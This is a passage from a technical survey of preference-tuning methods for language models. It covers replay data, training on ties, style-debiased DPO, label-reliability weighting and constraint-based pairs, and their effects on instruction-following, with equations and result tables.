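| General prompts with its own answers, chosen tokens only | −4.0 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| General prompts with its own answers, full probabilities (InstructReplay) | −2.6 | 2.4 | 0.85 |

All six methods taught the models about equally many facts, so replay cost almost nothing in what they learned.

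The choice of prompts had the largest effect. Penalizing changes to the model's probabilities on the factual answers hardly helped, partly because those answers are so short that the penalty applied to about a tenth as many tokens. Unprompted text, the closest match to InstructGPT's pretraining mix, recovered about two thirds of the loss on IFEval, and answers to real instructions recovered nearly all of it.

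Scores fell by an average of 3.1 points when the model replayed its own answers, and by 7.5 when it replayed the dataset's answers to the same prompts with the same loss. The dataset's answers have their own style, so learning them shifts the model toward yet another style. Replaying the model's own answers did better in five of the six settings, but much of the average advantage comes from one model, SmolLM3, which lost 18 and 12 points on MMLU when it replayed the dataset's answers. Shi and colleagues suspected a formatting quirk in those answers and removed it, but the MMLU scores didn't recover. On IFEval alone the gap is 3.4 points, and the test used only 120 prompts. Developers have good reason to prefer a model's own answers, but the benefit for instruction-following may be modest.

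The researchers also fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, which Maiya and colleagues thought might explain why their own scores held steady. Without replay, the adapters gave limited protection. IFEval scores still fell by about 24 points, and the models learned only a third as many facts.

#### Would it work for preference tuning?

Shi and colleagues show that, close to the original model, the replay loss acts as a quadratic penalty on changes that would alter its behavior on the replayed prompts. The two-feature example can include such a penalty. If compliance and style vary equally and independently in the replayed answers, the equilibrium for the styled data becomes

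```
Σ θ̃ + κ · θ̃ = (2/β) · μ
```

where κ grows with the weight on replay. For κ = 0.5, the solution is (2/β)(0.2, 0.6). The style weight has shrunk from 1 to 0.6 and compliance has gained a little, but style is still well ahead. The ratio of style to compliance is 2 + 1/(2κ), so it stays above 2 however heavily the developer weights replay. Original pairs can put compliance ahead of style, but replay in this simple model can't.

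Real models, whose features can depend on the prompt, can do better if the replayed prompts include requests that forbid the style. Using the style in response to those requests then carries a high penalty, so the model can learn to be warm in general and plain on request. Even a thousand replayed conversations wouldn't have this effect if none of them included explicit limits.

Yamamoto and Kawahara also include replay in their style-debiased version of DPO. The general prompts in *Open Character Training* differ from replay because the teacher answered those in character too.

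### Rehearsal with preference pairs

Replay data can also be preference pairs. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes models that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and news work by further training open Qwen models. Earlier training stages had weakened some general abilities, so the developers included what they call rehearsal pairs in the first of two DPO stages.

The prompts came from public collections on mathematics, safety, science, instruction-following and other languages. Several open models answered each prompt. A judge from a different model family compared the answers in pairs, using subject-specific criteria and, as a reference, the collection's own answer. The answer that won most often became the chosen response. The rejected response was the answer from the model in training if that answer ranked third or lower, and the runner-up otherwise.

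These are new pairs on general prompts, so they aren't original candidate data in the sense used here. The judge used the collection's own answer as a guide, but that answer didn't appear in the pair. Like original pairs, they have the advantage of comparing responses on quality. They also avoid a fixed author on each side, since any model in the pool could write the preferred or rejected response.

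The first DPO stage raised scores for other languages by 9.1 percent, reasoning by 5.1 percent and safety by 4.5 percent, but lowered writing by 3.3 percent and coding by 2.9 percent. Scores for following protocols and carrying out tasks, the closest of these measures to instruction-following, fell by 0.3 percent. These figures don't isolate the effect of rehearsal, because the training mixture also contained a large amount of legal and other professional material. The finished large model scored 91.4 on instruction-following, compared with 85.6 for the Qwen model it started from, but its training also included reinforcement learning.

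Chen and colleagues also found that plain supervised fine-tuning quickly damaged general abilities, even with a broad mixture that included general replay data, and they dropped this fine-tuning as a separate stage. Replay can therefore fail, despite the optimistic results in *InstructReplay*, and whether it does probably depends on how the developer chooses and weights the data.

### How much to mix in

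Two developers could both report "half replay" and train very different models, because the share can be measured in sequences, tokens or loss weight. In *InstructReplay*, saved answers made up half of the training sequences but about nine tenths of the tokens, because they were much longer than the factual answers. Their loss, averaged within each sequence, had a weight of only 0.25, or a fifth of the total weight.

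Using any replay mattered more than how heavily it was weighted. For Qwen3-4B, raising the weight λ from 0 to 0.25 cut the average decline from 20.3 points to 1.4. The decline was 2.2 points at λ = 1 and 1.2 at λ = 4. The gain in correct answers about the new facts was 8.8 points without replay, 10.0 at λ = 0.25, 8.8 at λ = 1 and 7.4 at λ = 4, so the heaviest replay reduced learning. Shi and colleagues tried no weights between 0 and 0.25 and kept the number of saved answers fixed, so much less replay might also work.

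Chen and colleagues searched for the best proportions automatically. They trained models on different mixtures, fitted a statistical model that predicted the quality of untested ones, and used its predictions to choose the next mixtures to try. They used a smaller model for most of the early runs and scored each mixture by the geometric mean of its test results, which drops further than an ordinary average when one result is weak. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5 but have a geometric mean of 0.3.

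The final mixture raised this measure from 0.20, for proportions chosen by hand, to 0.70. But the best mixture for the small model was worse for the large one than the hand-picked proportions. A developer can use a small model to narrow the options but should choose the final proportions by testing them on the model that will be released. The search also protects only the abilities its tests measure. If no test includes a prompt that forbids the style, the highest-scoring mixture could still produce a model that violates such prompts.

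#### Keeping a style that the developer wants

In *InstructReplay*, learning the new facts didn't conflict with keeping the old way of answering. The method brought general replies back to 85 percent of their original length. This counted as a success because nobody wanted the terse style, but it would have been a failure for a developer who wanted short answers everywhere. Similarly, replaying a model's plain answers to everyday questions will make it less warm, which is a problem if the model is supposed to be warm.

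The effect depends on whether the added data opposes the style or just lacks it. Neutral data may dilute a style much less than its share suggests, as Zhang and colleagues found in their experiment with a few planted pairs. Data that opposes the style has a much stronger effect, so its placement matters more than its amount. Original pairs and replayed answers can go mainly on prompts with explicit limits, leaving the styled data to shape the tone of responses to other prompts.

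Trainers can probably reduce the styled data as well. When Karouzos and colleagues used only a tenth of their teacher-written news data, the DPO model's win rate on news fell from 78.5 to 77.1 percent. They didn't measure how much of the teacher's style remained, but the model evidently learned most of what the judge rewarded from a tenth of the data.

None of these experiments compares a model trained on a styled dataset with one trained on the same dataset plus its original pairs. Curci and colleagues came closest, but they tested original and replacement responses separately, not together. A direct test would keep the styled pairs fixed and add an equal number of original pairs, styled-over-original pairs or, as a control for longer training, further styled pairs on new prompts. Each model would answer the same prompts with and without a limit that forbids the style. If the two-feature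 example is a fair guide, only the original pairs should improve compliance, and they should leave most of the style in place.

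## Trials of using ties and changing their weight

Original pairs help because they compare responses without rewarding the new style. Ties, which developers usually discard, can help in a similar way. If two responses are equally good and only one has the style, the pair is evidence that the style doesn't determine quality.

### Adding a third outcome to DPO

DPO assumes that one response in every pair is better than the other. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the developers of Llama 3 dropped pairs with similar responses, and those of Qwen2 kept only the most and least preferred of several samples. To find out what is lost by leaving out ties, Chen and colleagues trained translation and summarization models with and without them. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence,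 and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a tie. The researchers added each tie to the training data with the slightly higher-scoring translation marked as chosen.

Adding these ties to ordinary DPO made the models' output worse, which supports the usual practice. It also kept the models closer to the reference model. If each response in a tie would win half of all comparisons, the ideal reward margin is zero, so the tuned model should keep the odds the reference model gave the two responses. Ties made up half of the translation data, and the effect was strongest there.

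To get this restraint without the loss in quality, Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry model with two older models that allow a third outcome. Rao and Kupper proposed the first in 1967, reasoning that judges can't perceive differences below some threshold α. For a reward margin m, the chances are

```
P(first response wins)   =  σ(m − α)
P(second response wins)  =  σ(−m − α)
P(tie)                   =  the remainder
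```

With α = ln 3, two equal responses tie half the time. At a margin of 2, the better response wins 71 percent of the time, ties 25 percent and loses 4 percent. Under Bradley–Terry, it would win 88 percent of the time and lose 12 percent. The other model, introduced by Davidson in 1970, makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. With both models, training raises the margin on clear pairs and pulls it toward zero on ties.

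Both versions of DPO used the ties and did about as well as ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the reference model. After ordinary DPO on clear pairs with β = 0.1, the margins on held-out translation ties had a standard deviation of 13.2, so the model strongly preferred one of two nearly equal translations in most cases. Adding ties to ordinary DPO reduced the standard deviation to 4.8, and the Rao–Kupper version reduced it to 1.3. Strong preferences between translations that the metric scored almost equally must come from something the metric doesn't measure, which could be style or noise.

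### A loss with its minimum at zero

Apart from a constant, the Rao–Kupper loss for a tie is log(1 + e^(α−m)) + log(1 + e^(α+m)). Setting α to zero leaves

```
L_tie = log(1 + e^−m) + log(1 + e^m)
```

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss with one response labeled as chosen, and the second is the same loss with the labels swapped. A developer can therefore get this loss from unmodified DPO software by including each tie twice, once in each direction. Including each tie only once, in a random direction, gives half this loss on average. Moya and colleagues propose this method, tie training, as the remedy for the spurious learning they analyzed.

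The slope of the loss is

```
dL_tie/dm = σ(m) − σ(−m) = tanh(m/2)
```

which is negative when m is below zero and positive when it is above. The only minimum is at m = 0, where the loss is 2 ln 2, or about 1.386. At a margin of 2, the two terms are 0.127 and 2.127. The label that agrees with the model's preference pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.119, and the opposite label pushes it down with a strength of 0.881. The two don't cancel because DPO reacts more strongly to pairs the model gets wrong.

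Training on ties restrains style without affecting compliance because only features that differ between the two responses contribute to the margin m. If both responses comply equally, the compliance weight adds nothing to m, however large it is, and the slope with respect to that weight is zero. Training can only shrink m by reducing the weights on the features that do differ. These can include features nobody thought to list, which is an advantage over pairs built to oppose one known habit.

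A judge's own taste in style matters most when the judge has to pick the slightly better of two nearly equal responses. Training on these picks could strengthen a stylistic habit in the model, a problem that balanced labels avoid.

#### Ties in the two-feature example

Replacing half the data in the two-feature example with balanced ties that differ by 1 in style gives an average difference of μ = (0.25, 0.5). The equilibrium equations become

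```
0.25·θ̃_c + 0.25·θ̃_s = (2/β) · 0.25
0.25·θ̃_c + 1.00·θ̃_s = (2/β) · 0.50
```

The solution is (2/β)(0.67, 0.33), so compliance now has twice the weight of style. For a share t of ties, the weights are

```
θ̃_c = (2/β) · 2t / (1 + t)        θ̃_s = (2/β) · (1 − t) / (1 + t)
```

As in the table for original pairs, the last two columns show how far tuning shifts the log-odds when β = 0.1.

| Share of ties | Compliance weight (× 2/β) | Style weight (× 2/β) | Toward a plain reply, style forbidden | Toward the style, ordinary prompt |
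| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −20 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.82 | −13 | 16 |
| 33% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 7 | 7 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.11 | 16 | 2 |

The break-even share for ties is a third, the same as for original pairs that all differ in compliance. But ties preserve less of the style. On ordinary prompts, an even mix with ties leaves a shift of about 7 toward the style, compared with 12 for an even mix with original pairs.

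That drawback matters when the developer wants the style. If the goal is a warm assistant, a warm answer to an everyday question is better than a plain one, so labeling them as a tie partly undoes the tuning. Tie training is better suited to unintended habits, such as a generator's frequent use of bold headings, than to a style the developer chose.

The table also describes only the end of training. Ties have no effect at the start, because all margins begin at zero, where the slope of the tie loss is zero. The first update therefore still raises the style weight twice as much as the compliance weight. When training on the even mix follows the exact loss in small steps, style stays ahead until each feature contributes about 0.9 to the margin. After that, compliance keeps growing and the style contribution falls back toward ln 2, or about 0.69. A short run could stop before compliance overtakes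 style.

### Hotels with irrelevant details

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on the hotel task described earlier, where the model had learned to rely on irrelevant details. They built informative ties by pairing hotels of nearly equal quality whose irrelevant details differed as much as possible, and chose the winners at random. For comparison, they built uninformative ties, in which those details differed little. Both times, they kept all the ordinary pairs and added 30 percent ties. The table shows how often the model chose the better hotel.

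| Training data | Familiar data | Irrelevant details random | Irrelevant details reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Extra training data can't explain the whole improvement, since both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, and the model trained with informative ties scored 10 points higher on the reversed test. Accuracy on familiar data hardly changed. The model had apparently learned enough about real quality that it didn't need the shortcut.

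The model with informative ties did better with reversed details than with random ones, possibly because reversed details reduce every margin roughly in proportion to the difference in quality. If the model relies on them only a little, the margins shrink but keep the right sign. Random details are sometimes large when the difference in quality is small, and then even slight reliance on them can give the margin the wrong sign.

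The theory also predicts that informative ties will help more. In the simplest case, tie training multiplies the size of the spurious weights by at most

```
a·v / ( a·v + (1 − a)·u )
```

where a is the share of ordinary pairs, v is the average squared difference in style within them, and u is the same average within the ties. If u equals v, 10 percent ties leave up to 90 percent of the weight. If u is five times v, they leave at most 64 percent, and 30 percent ties leave at most 32 percent. Simulations with linear models matched this formula.

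In experiments with small neural networks, making ties a quarter of the data raised accuracy on reversed correlations from about 25 percent to about 70 percent. The gain appeared only with large training sets, because with few pairs, errors from the small sample hid most of the benefit.

The researchers knew which hotels were tied because they had written the formula for a hotel's quality. Developers lack this advantage, and the researchers describe finding ties automatically as an open problem.

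### Choosing which ties to use

Training on thousands of ties takes computation, and some ties have very little effect. In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues look for the most useful ties in an existing pool. They start from the slope tanh(m/2), which is zero when a model is already indifferent between two tied responses, so training on that tie changes nothing.

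For log-linear models, they derive a formula for how much each tie would reduce reliance on spurious features. The effect depends on the slope and on whether the tie's style difference points in a direction that reduces the model's current reliance after the other weights readjust. Some ties increase reliance. In simulations that added one tie at a time, the formula correctly predicted whether reliance would rise or fall 99.8 percent of the time.

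Calculating this for a language model requires gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature. A rule that uses only the margins takes less compute. The developer trains a model with DPO on the ordinary pairs, calculates its margin on every candidate tie, and keeps the ties with the largest margins in either direction. The developer then trains a fresh model on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties. If the style differences follow a bell curve with the same spread as in the ordinary data, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to m · tanh(m/2). A tie with a margin of 2 then has about 12 times the expected benefit of one with a margin of 0.5.

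Moya and colleagues tried both rules on Llama 3.2 1B with two tasks. One was a version of the hotel task. In the other, the emoji task, the safer of two responses was always the better one, and it usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. They made ties for the emoji task by deleting every emoji from a copy of the safer response. The table shows accuracy after training with 500 ties, when the correlations were reversed in the test.

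| Task | Ties chosen at random | Ties with the largest margins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 ties with large margins did better than 750 random ones, though the advantage shrinks as the selection approaches the whole pool. Selecting by margin also matched the gradient-based rule, which takes more compute, on hotels and beat it on emojis, so there is little reason to compute the gradients.

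The rule is riskier when the pool contains false ties, which are pairs where one response is actually better. A large margin can mean that the model relies on style, but it can also mean that the model correctly favors the better response. Picking the pairs with the largest margins would then select many of the false ties. This problem barely arose in the experiment, because deleting emojis can't make a response less safe. It would arise in a pool that a judge had assembled from natural responses.

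### Reversing the ties

Balanced ties slow the push toward style. Style-debiased DPO (Yamamoto and Kawahara, September 2026) tries to cancel that push from the first update. It uses the hidden ties in their data, where the reference answer and the model's own answer are both factually right.

A judge model scores how well the two answers agree on the facts, from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the pair counts as having a real factual difference and keeps its label. Above 0.5, the method swaps the label, so the model's own answer becomes the chosen one, and gives the pair a weight of

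```
w = p / (1 − p)
```

where p is the share of pairs with a real factual difference. The paper illustrates this with five pairs, two with a factual difference and three that differ only in style. Every pair pushes the model one step toward the style of the reference answers, and the first two also push it one step toward the facts. Ordinary DPO ends up five steps toward the style and two toward the facts. With p = 2/5, the weight is 2/3. The reversed pairs then contribute 3 × (−2/3) = −2 steps of style, which exactly cancels the +2 from the other pairs, and the two steps toward the facts remain.

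Yamamoto and Kawahara tested this on models that had just learned new material through further pretraining. One test had multiple-choice questions about 265 articles, and the other covered facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for in a given year. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test and model | Style-only pairs | Before preference tuning | DPO | Style-debiased DPO |
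| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Articles, Llama 3 8B | 66% | 56.2 | 56.0 | 59.2 |
| Changing facts, Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 88.5 | 73.8 | 98.2 |
| Changing facts, Qwen3 8B | 87% | 84.4 | 48.5 | 89.0 |
| Changing facts, Gemma 4 E2B | 27% | 68.4 | 67.3 | 91.6 |

Ordinary DPO did the most damage where style-only pairs were most common, as expected if it was training the model away from correct answers. Style-debiased DPO improved every model. Dropping the style-only pairs wasn't enough on the article questions, where DPO on the remaining pairs reached only 56.1 percent at the same learning rate.

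The article result is less secure than the others. The scores in that row come from the best checkpoint of each run. Over three runs with different random seeds, the best checkpoints of style-debiased DPO averaged 58.6 percent, while the final checkpoints averaged 56.8 percent, which is barely above the starting point. The tests on changing facts used a single seed, but most of those gains are too large for variation between seeds to matter much.

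Style-debiased DPO also made the model's answers much longer, although it was meant to leave style unchanged. On the article questions, the reference answers averaged 61 words and the model's own answers averaged 135. On the test, the model's answers averaged 28 words before preference tuning, 200 at the best checkpoint of style-debiased DPO, and 382 at the end. Longer answers often helped, because the model recalled the story before choosing an option. But 14 percent of the final model's responses reached the length limit, typically after the model had answered near the start and then repeated a sentence.

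In early runs, most answers didn't stop when they should have. Every reference answer ended in the same way, followed by a stop marker, so reversing two thirds of the pairs trained the model not to stop. Leaving the marker out of the probability sums fixed most of the problem.

### Reversed labels or random ones?

Moya and colleagues warn that labeling ties in one direction introduces a bias. Yamamoto and Kawahara reply that this bias is deliberate and sized to cancel the bias in the remaining pairs, and they object that random labels remove only the ties' push toward the style. In the five-pair example, random labels would leave two steps of style on average, the same as dropping the ties.

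The two-feature example can show the effect of each choice if we replace factual accuracy with compliance. Half of its pairs are hidden ties, so p = 1/2 and reversed pairs get a weight of 1.

| Treatment of the hidden ties | First push toward style, relative to compliance | Final weights for compliance and style (× 2/β) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary labels | Twice as strong | (0, 1) |
| Dropped | Equal | (0.5, 0.5) |
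| Random labels | Equal | (1, 0) |
| Reversed, weight 1 | None | (2, −1) |

Each side is right about a different stage of training. Only reversing pairs removes the push toward the style in the first update. By the end of training, however, reversal makes the model avoid the style even on prompts that allow it. This happens because the pairs with a real difference lose influence as the model learns compliance, while the reversed pairs keep pushing against the style. With random labels, the first update still pushes the model toward the style, but the model has no style weight by the end.

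The style weight disappears in this example because every pair that isn't a tie differs by exactly 1 in compliance, so compliance alone can explain all of those labels. In real data, some style weight would probably remain. The overshoot is consistent with the article experiment, where the answers grew even longer than the responses that reversal had favored. Yamamoto and Kawahara acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the start of training, and they rely on low learning rates and early stopping to stay near that point.

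To cancel the push toward a style, reversal also assumes that every pair has the same style difference. Random labels don't need this assumption. Yamamoto and Kawahara's data mixed multiple-choice and free-text questions, whose answers differ in style, but little of the push remained because the two formats had almost the same share of factual errors. If one subject had far more ties than another, reversal would leave a push toward the style in one and away from it in the other. Yamamoto and Kawahara call a version of their method with random labels a natural comparison, but they haven't run it.

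The final weights for reversal would be a failure for a developer who wants a warm assistant. On an everyday prompt with β = 0.1, they lower the odds of the warm reply over the plain one by a factor of e^20. Ordinary DPO raises those odds by the same factor.

### Letting the model judge its own labels

Other methods estimate during training how much to trust each preference pair. They base this estimate on the reward margin, so they need no separate judge.

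*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) combines three treatments of each pair: keeping the label, reversing it, and applying a tie loss, log(1 + e^|m|), which is also lowest when the margin m is zero. The method mostly keeps the label when the margin is well above the recent average and mostly reverses it when the margin is well below. Near the average, it gives the tie loss more weight. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, models trained with PLC-DPO won 60.5 percent of comparisons with ordinary DPO, against 55.5 percent for the next-best method.

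When Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30 percent of the training pairs with pairs that had equal quality scores, their method's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. In another test, however, removing the tie treatment lowered the average win rate only from 59.0 to 57.6 percent, while removing the option to reverse labels lowered it to 51.6. The method also distinguished real ties only weakly. In a separate dataset with several human ratings per pair, it gave the tie treatment an average weight of 0.100 when most raters saw a tie and 0.081 when they unanimously preferred one response.

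*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair a single weight. A weight of 1 means full trust in the label, 0 means reversing it, and 1/2 means the pair is uninformative, as with a tie. Pairs whose labels agree with the model keep a weight of 1, and a penalty discourages lowering the other weights without strong evidence. With 10 to 30 percent of labels deliberately flipped, the model trained with this method won 54.1 percent of comparisons with a DPO model trained on clean labels. PLC-DPO won 54.0 percent, and DPO on the flipped labels won 40.7 percent.

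On average, the newer method applied 40 percent of its total correction to pairs with flipped labels, while PLC-DPO applied 20 percent, no better than chance. Luo and colleagues also prove that any such method with one label per pair will misjudge whether a label is flipped with a probability of at least 1/(1 + e^|d|), even when given the true margin d. At a margin of 2, that minimum is 12 percent. Their guarantees don't cover ties, which they leave for future work.

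These methods could backfire on styled data. Suppose a developer adds original pairs to protect instruction-following, including some in which the worse response has the style. In the earlier table of held-out margins, such a pair had a margin of −1.2 when most others were well above zero. A method that treats a negative margin as a labeling error would weaken or reverse that pair, even though the model learns to comply from it. Both studies tested noise with random label flips, which don't create this problem. Cho and colleagues note that the margin can be misleading when the model and its reference model share systematic errors.

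### How to tell that a pair is a tie

The studies identified ties in very different ways. Moya and colleagues used a known formula for quality or edited one response. Yamamoto and Kawahara used a judge. Chen and colleagues used a metric for translations, but for summaries they first trained a DPO model and treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie. That conflicts with the selection rule for known ties, which keeps the largest margins. A small margin is a reasonable sign that two responses are tied, but the model can learn least from those ties. The most useful ties for countering a style are pairs to which the model wrongly gives a large margin, so researchers need another way to identify them.

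A judge can check rejected answers for factual errors, but its findings depend on the material it is given. For the multiple-choice article questions, Yamamoto and Kawahara found errors in about 11 percent of rejected answers when the judge compared the two answers directly, and in about 33 percent when it checked them against the source article. Switching from the first method to the second raises the weight on reversed pairs from about 0.13 to 0.5 and changes which pairs are reversed.

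Wrongly judging a pair to be a tie does more harm if the method reverses the label than if it assigns one at random. A pair with a random label contributes nothing, on average, to the first update, whereas a reversed label trains the model to prefer the worse response. In the two-feature example with random labels, misjudging one in five of the pairs that differ in compliance lowers the final compliance weight from 1 to 0.8 and leaves the style weight at zero.

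The most serious mistake for instruction-following would be to define a tie wrongly. The judge that compared answers directly had instructions to ignore differences in "format, length, verbosity, or level of detail". By that standard, "Yes" and a three-paragraph essay that reaches the same conclusion are tied, even when the prompt asked for one word. If "Yes" was the chosen response, style-debiased DPO would reverse the pair and train the model to break the one-word limit.

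Something similar may have happened in the experiment. One free-text prompt required the last line to begin with "Answer:". The model's own response used bracketed headings such as "[Answer]" instead, at least in the excerpt the paper prints. The judge gave this response 0.9 for accuracy, so the method reversed the pair to favor it.

The same experiment measured the share of answers in a format that the scoring program could read, which is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring instruction-following. The share was 95.4 percent before preference tuning, 93.4 percent after style-debiased DPO, and 97.1 percent after ordinary DPO at the same learning rate. Style-debiased DPO gave the most accurate answers but was slightly worse at presenting them as the prompt required. A higher learning rate did far more harm, lowering the share for ordinary DPO to 63.9 percent.

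None of the studies ran IFEval or a similar test of instruction-following. The hotel and emoji tasks measured choices between two options, and Chen and colleagues measured the quality of translations and summaries. The two reliability methods were evaluated mainly on win rates from judge models, which can rise while compliance with instructions falls. Tie training reduced reliance on known irrelevant features in controlled tasks, but the idea that it helps a model answer in one word when asked is still an inference from the theory.

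Prompts with checkable limits would make that test easier, because a program can sort the pairs before any judge sees them. If only one response passes the check, it should be the chosen one, whatever its style. If both pass, the pair is a candidate for a tie, and a judge can compare the rest of the content. Candidates should be plentiful, since by the earlier rough estimate, both of *Olmo 3*'s generators would pass or both would fail on about 59 percent of prompts as hard as IFEval's. Some of these pairs would still differ in accuracy or usefulness, and labeling them as ties would lose that information.

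## Trials of changing the pairs, the loss or the length of training

A program that checks whether responses obey the limits in their prompts can also label a whole preference dataset, so that every chosen response is preferred because it obeys its prompt. Labeling the pairs this way changes the direction in which training pushes the model. Most adjustments to the loss or the length of training only restrict how far the model moves in the original direction. They can reduce the damage from a uniform style, but they also weaken whatever effects the developer wanted from the data.

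### Pairs that differ in compliance

In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) defined 23 constraints that code can check, such as using a fixed number of parentheses or ending with a one-sentence summary. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model worked four to six of them into each of 48,000 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct then answered each prompt 64 times, and a program counted how many constraints each answer met. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and tuned the same 8B model on these pairs with DPO. Because one model wrote both responses and a program scored them, the preference labels didn't depend on which model wrote a response or on a judge's taste.

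The table shows IFEval scores after training on prompts with four constraints.

| Constraints met by the chosen response | By the rejected response | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 77.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 79.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 78.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 74.6 |

The size of the gap mattered much more than whether the chosen response was perfect. An answer that broke one constraint was as good a chosen response as one that broke none, provided the rejected answer was much worse. This agrees with the delta learning hypothesis. (The table compares datasets with each other, not with the untuned model, so it doesn't show how much any of them helped.)

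A likely reason is that two separately written answers differ in many accidental ways. If they also differ in three constraints, compliance is a large part of the difference, but if they differ in only one, the accidental differences may outweigh it. Another experiment in the study fits this explanation. Kim and colleagues built some pairs with a search method that makes both responses branch from the same opening, which leaves less room for accidental differences. On a test with four constraints per prompt, shared openings raised scores by an average of 3.2 points when the paired responses differed in one constraint, and by 0.9 points when they differed in three.

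Models trained on prompts with six constraints usually did worse than those trained on prompts with four, even when the test prompts also had six.

### Rejected under one prompt, chosen under another

A constraint-based pair still labels its rejected response as bad without including another prompt for which that response would be good. If the chosen responses happen to share a trait, such as being longer, the model can learn to produce that trait too.

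*Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (BPS; Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second prompt that reverses the preference between the same two responses. In the tomato example, the question has a one-word limit, so "Yes" is chosen and the warm essay is rejected. BPS would add a prompt that the essay does satisfy, perhaps "Explain warmly, in three paragraphs, whether a tomato is a fruit." Under that prompt, the essay is chosen and "Yes" is rejected. The loss is still ordinary DPO.

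In the two-feature example, both pairs differ by 1 in compliance, because each chosen response obeys its own prompt. The difference in style is −1 in one pair and 1 in the other. The averages are therefore μ = (1, 0) and Σ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], and the solution is (2/β)(1, 0), with no weight on style. The pairs' combined loss can fall below 2 ln 2 only if the model's reward margins depend on the prompt, because otherwise the two pairs would be the same comparison with opposite labels.

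Wang and colleagues built their data from 2,000 prompts containing checkable constraints. They collected answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct that met some constraints but not all, and the same model corrected them using hints from a Gemini model. This produced 1,443 ordinary pairs, in which the correction was the chosen answer. Gemini also wrote new prompts to fit the failed answers, so that the failed answer became the chosen one. Gemini excluded answers with factual errors or missing content, and a separate check kept 282 of these reversed pairs. In a blind audit of 200 held-out examples, human annotators agreed with the reversed preference 99 percent of the time.

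There were about five ordinary pairs for every reversed one. In the simplified model, if every ordinary pair favors the same style and every pair differs by 1 in compliance, training on the ordinary pairs alone splits the weight evenly between compliance and style. Adding any share of reversed pairs, however small, eventually moves all the weight to compliance, though a smaller share takes longer.

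The table compares BPS with training on the corrections alone and with two controls. One control shuffled the new prompts among the reversed pairs, so they no longer matched the responses. The other mechanically altered the violated constraints in the original prompts. Multi-IF tests instruction-following in three-turn conversations in eight languages.

| | Untuned | Corrections only | With shuffled prompts | With altered constraints | BPS |
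| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 87.2 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 88.6 | 90.3 |
| IFBench | 33.6 | 34.4 | 33.2 | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| Multi-IF, first turn | 85.7 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.9 |
| Multi-IF, third turn | 69.5 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

Training on corrections alone hardly changed the IFEval score and lowered the third-turn score by 3.3 points, even though every chosen response followed its prompt. It also raised the average length of IFBench answers from 1,584 to 5,920 tokens, compared with 2,565 tokens with BPS. So pairs built around constraints can still teach a model a habit such as writing longer answers.

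Much of the recovery on the third turn didn't require matching prompts. Shuffled prompts recovered about two thirds of the drop, and mechanically altered prompts recovered nearly all of it. That makes sense if reversed pairs act partly like ties, restraining any general preference for the corrected responses. IFBench is too small for the differences in its row to mean much.

The IFEval gain is probably smaller than the table shows. When Wang and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, BPS averaged 88.8 and corrections alone averaged 87.8.

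A more direct test used 146 held-out pairs under prompts that the originally rejected response satisfied. After training on corrections alone, the reward margin had the right sign in 6.8 percent of pairs, so training had shifted the odds in the wrong direction for almost all of them. BPS raised the figure to 62.3 percent and altered constraints raised it to 32.9 percent, while adding duplicate corrections left it unchanged. But the average margin under BPS was close to zero, so BPS mostly stopped the unwanted shift and taught the opposite preference only weakly.

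Two earlier methods use the same idea. *IOPO* (2024) takes two prompts and two responses and trains the model to prefer the matching combinations to the mismatched ones. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) reverses the constraints that a response broke, so that the response satisfies them. None of these experiments used a dataset with a deliberate house style, but such a dataset would suit the method well because the plain original responses already exist and a developer would only need prompts that call for them.

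### Correcting for length

In standard DPO, small changes to the log-probability of each token in a 400-token essay can add up to a log-ratio of 20. Length normalization divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, which turns that 20 into 0.05. A long response then has no advantage just from having more tokens.

Averaging the log-ratio over tokens doesn't remove the reward for a warm tone, because making warm words more likely still raises the average. It can also put extra pressure on short answers. If the rejected response is the single token "Yes" and the chosen one is a 400-token essay, their log-ratios are divided by 1 and 400, so the loss is 400 times as sensitive to "Yes" as to any one token in the essay, whereas standard DPO weights all these tokens equally.

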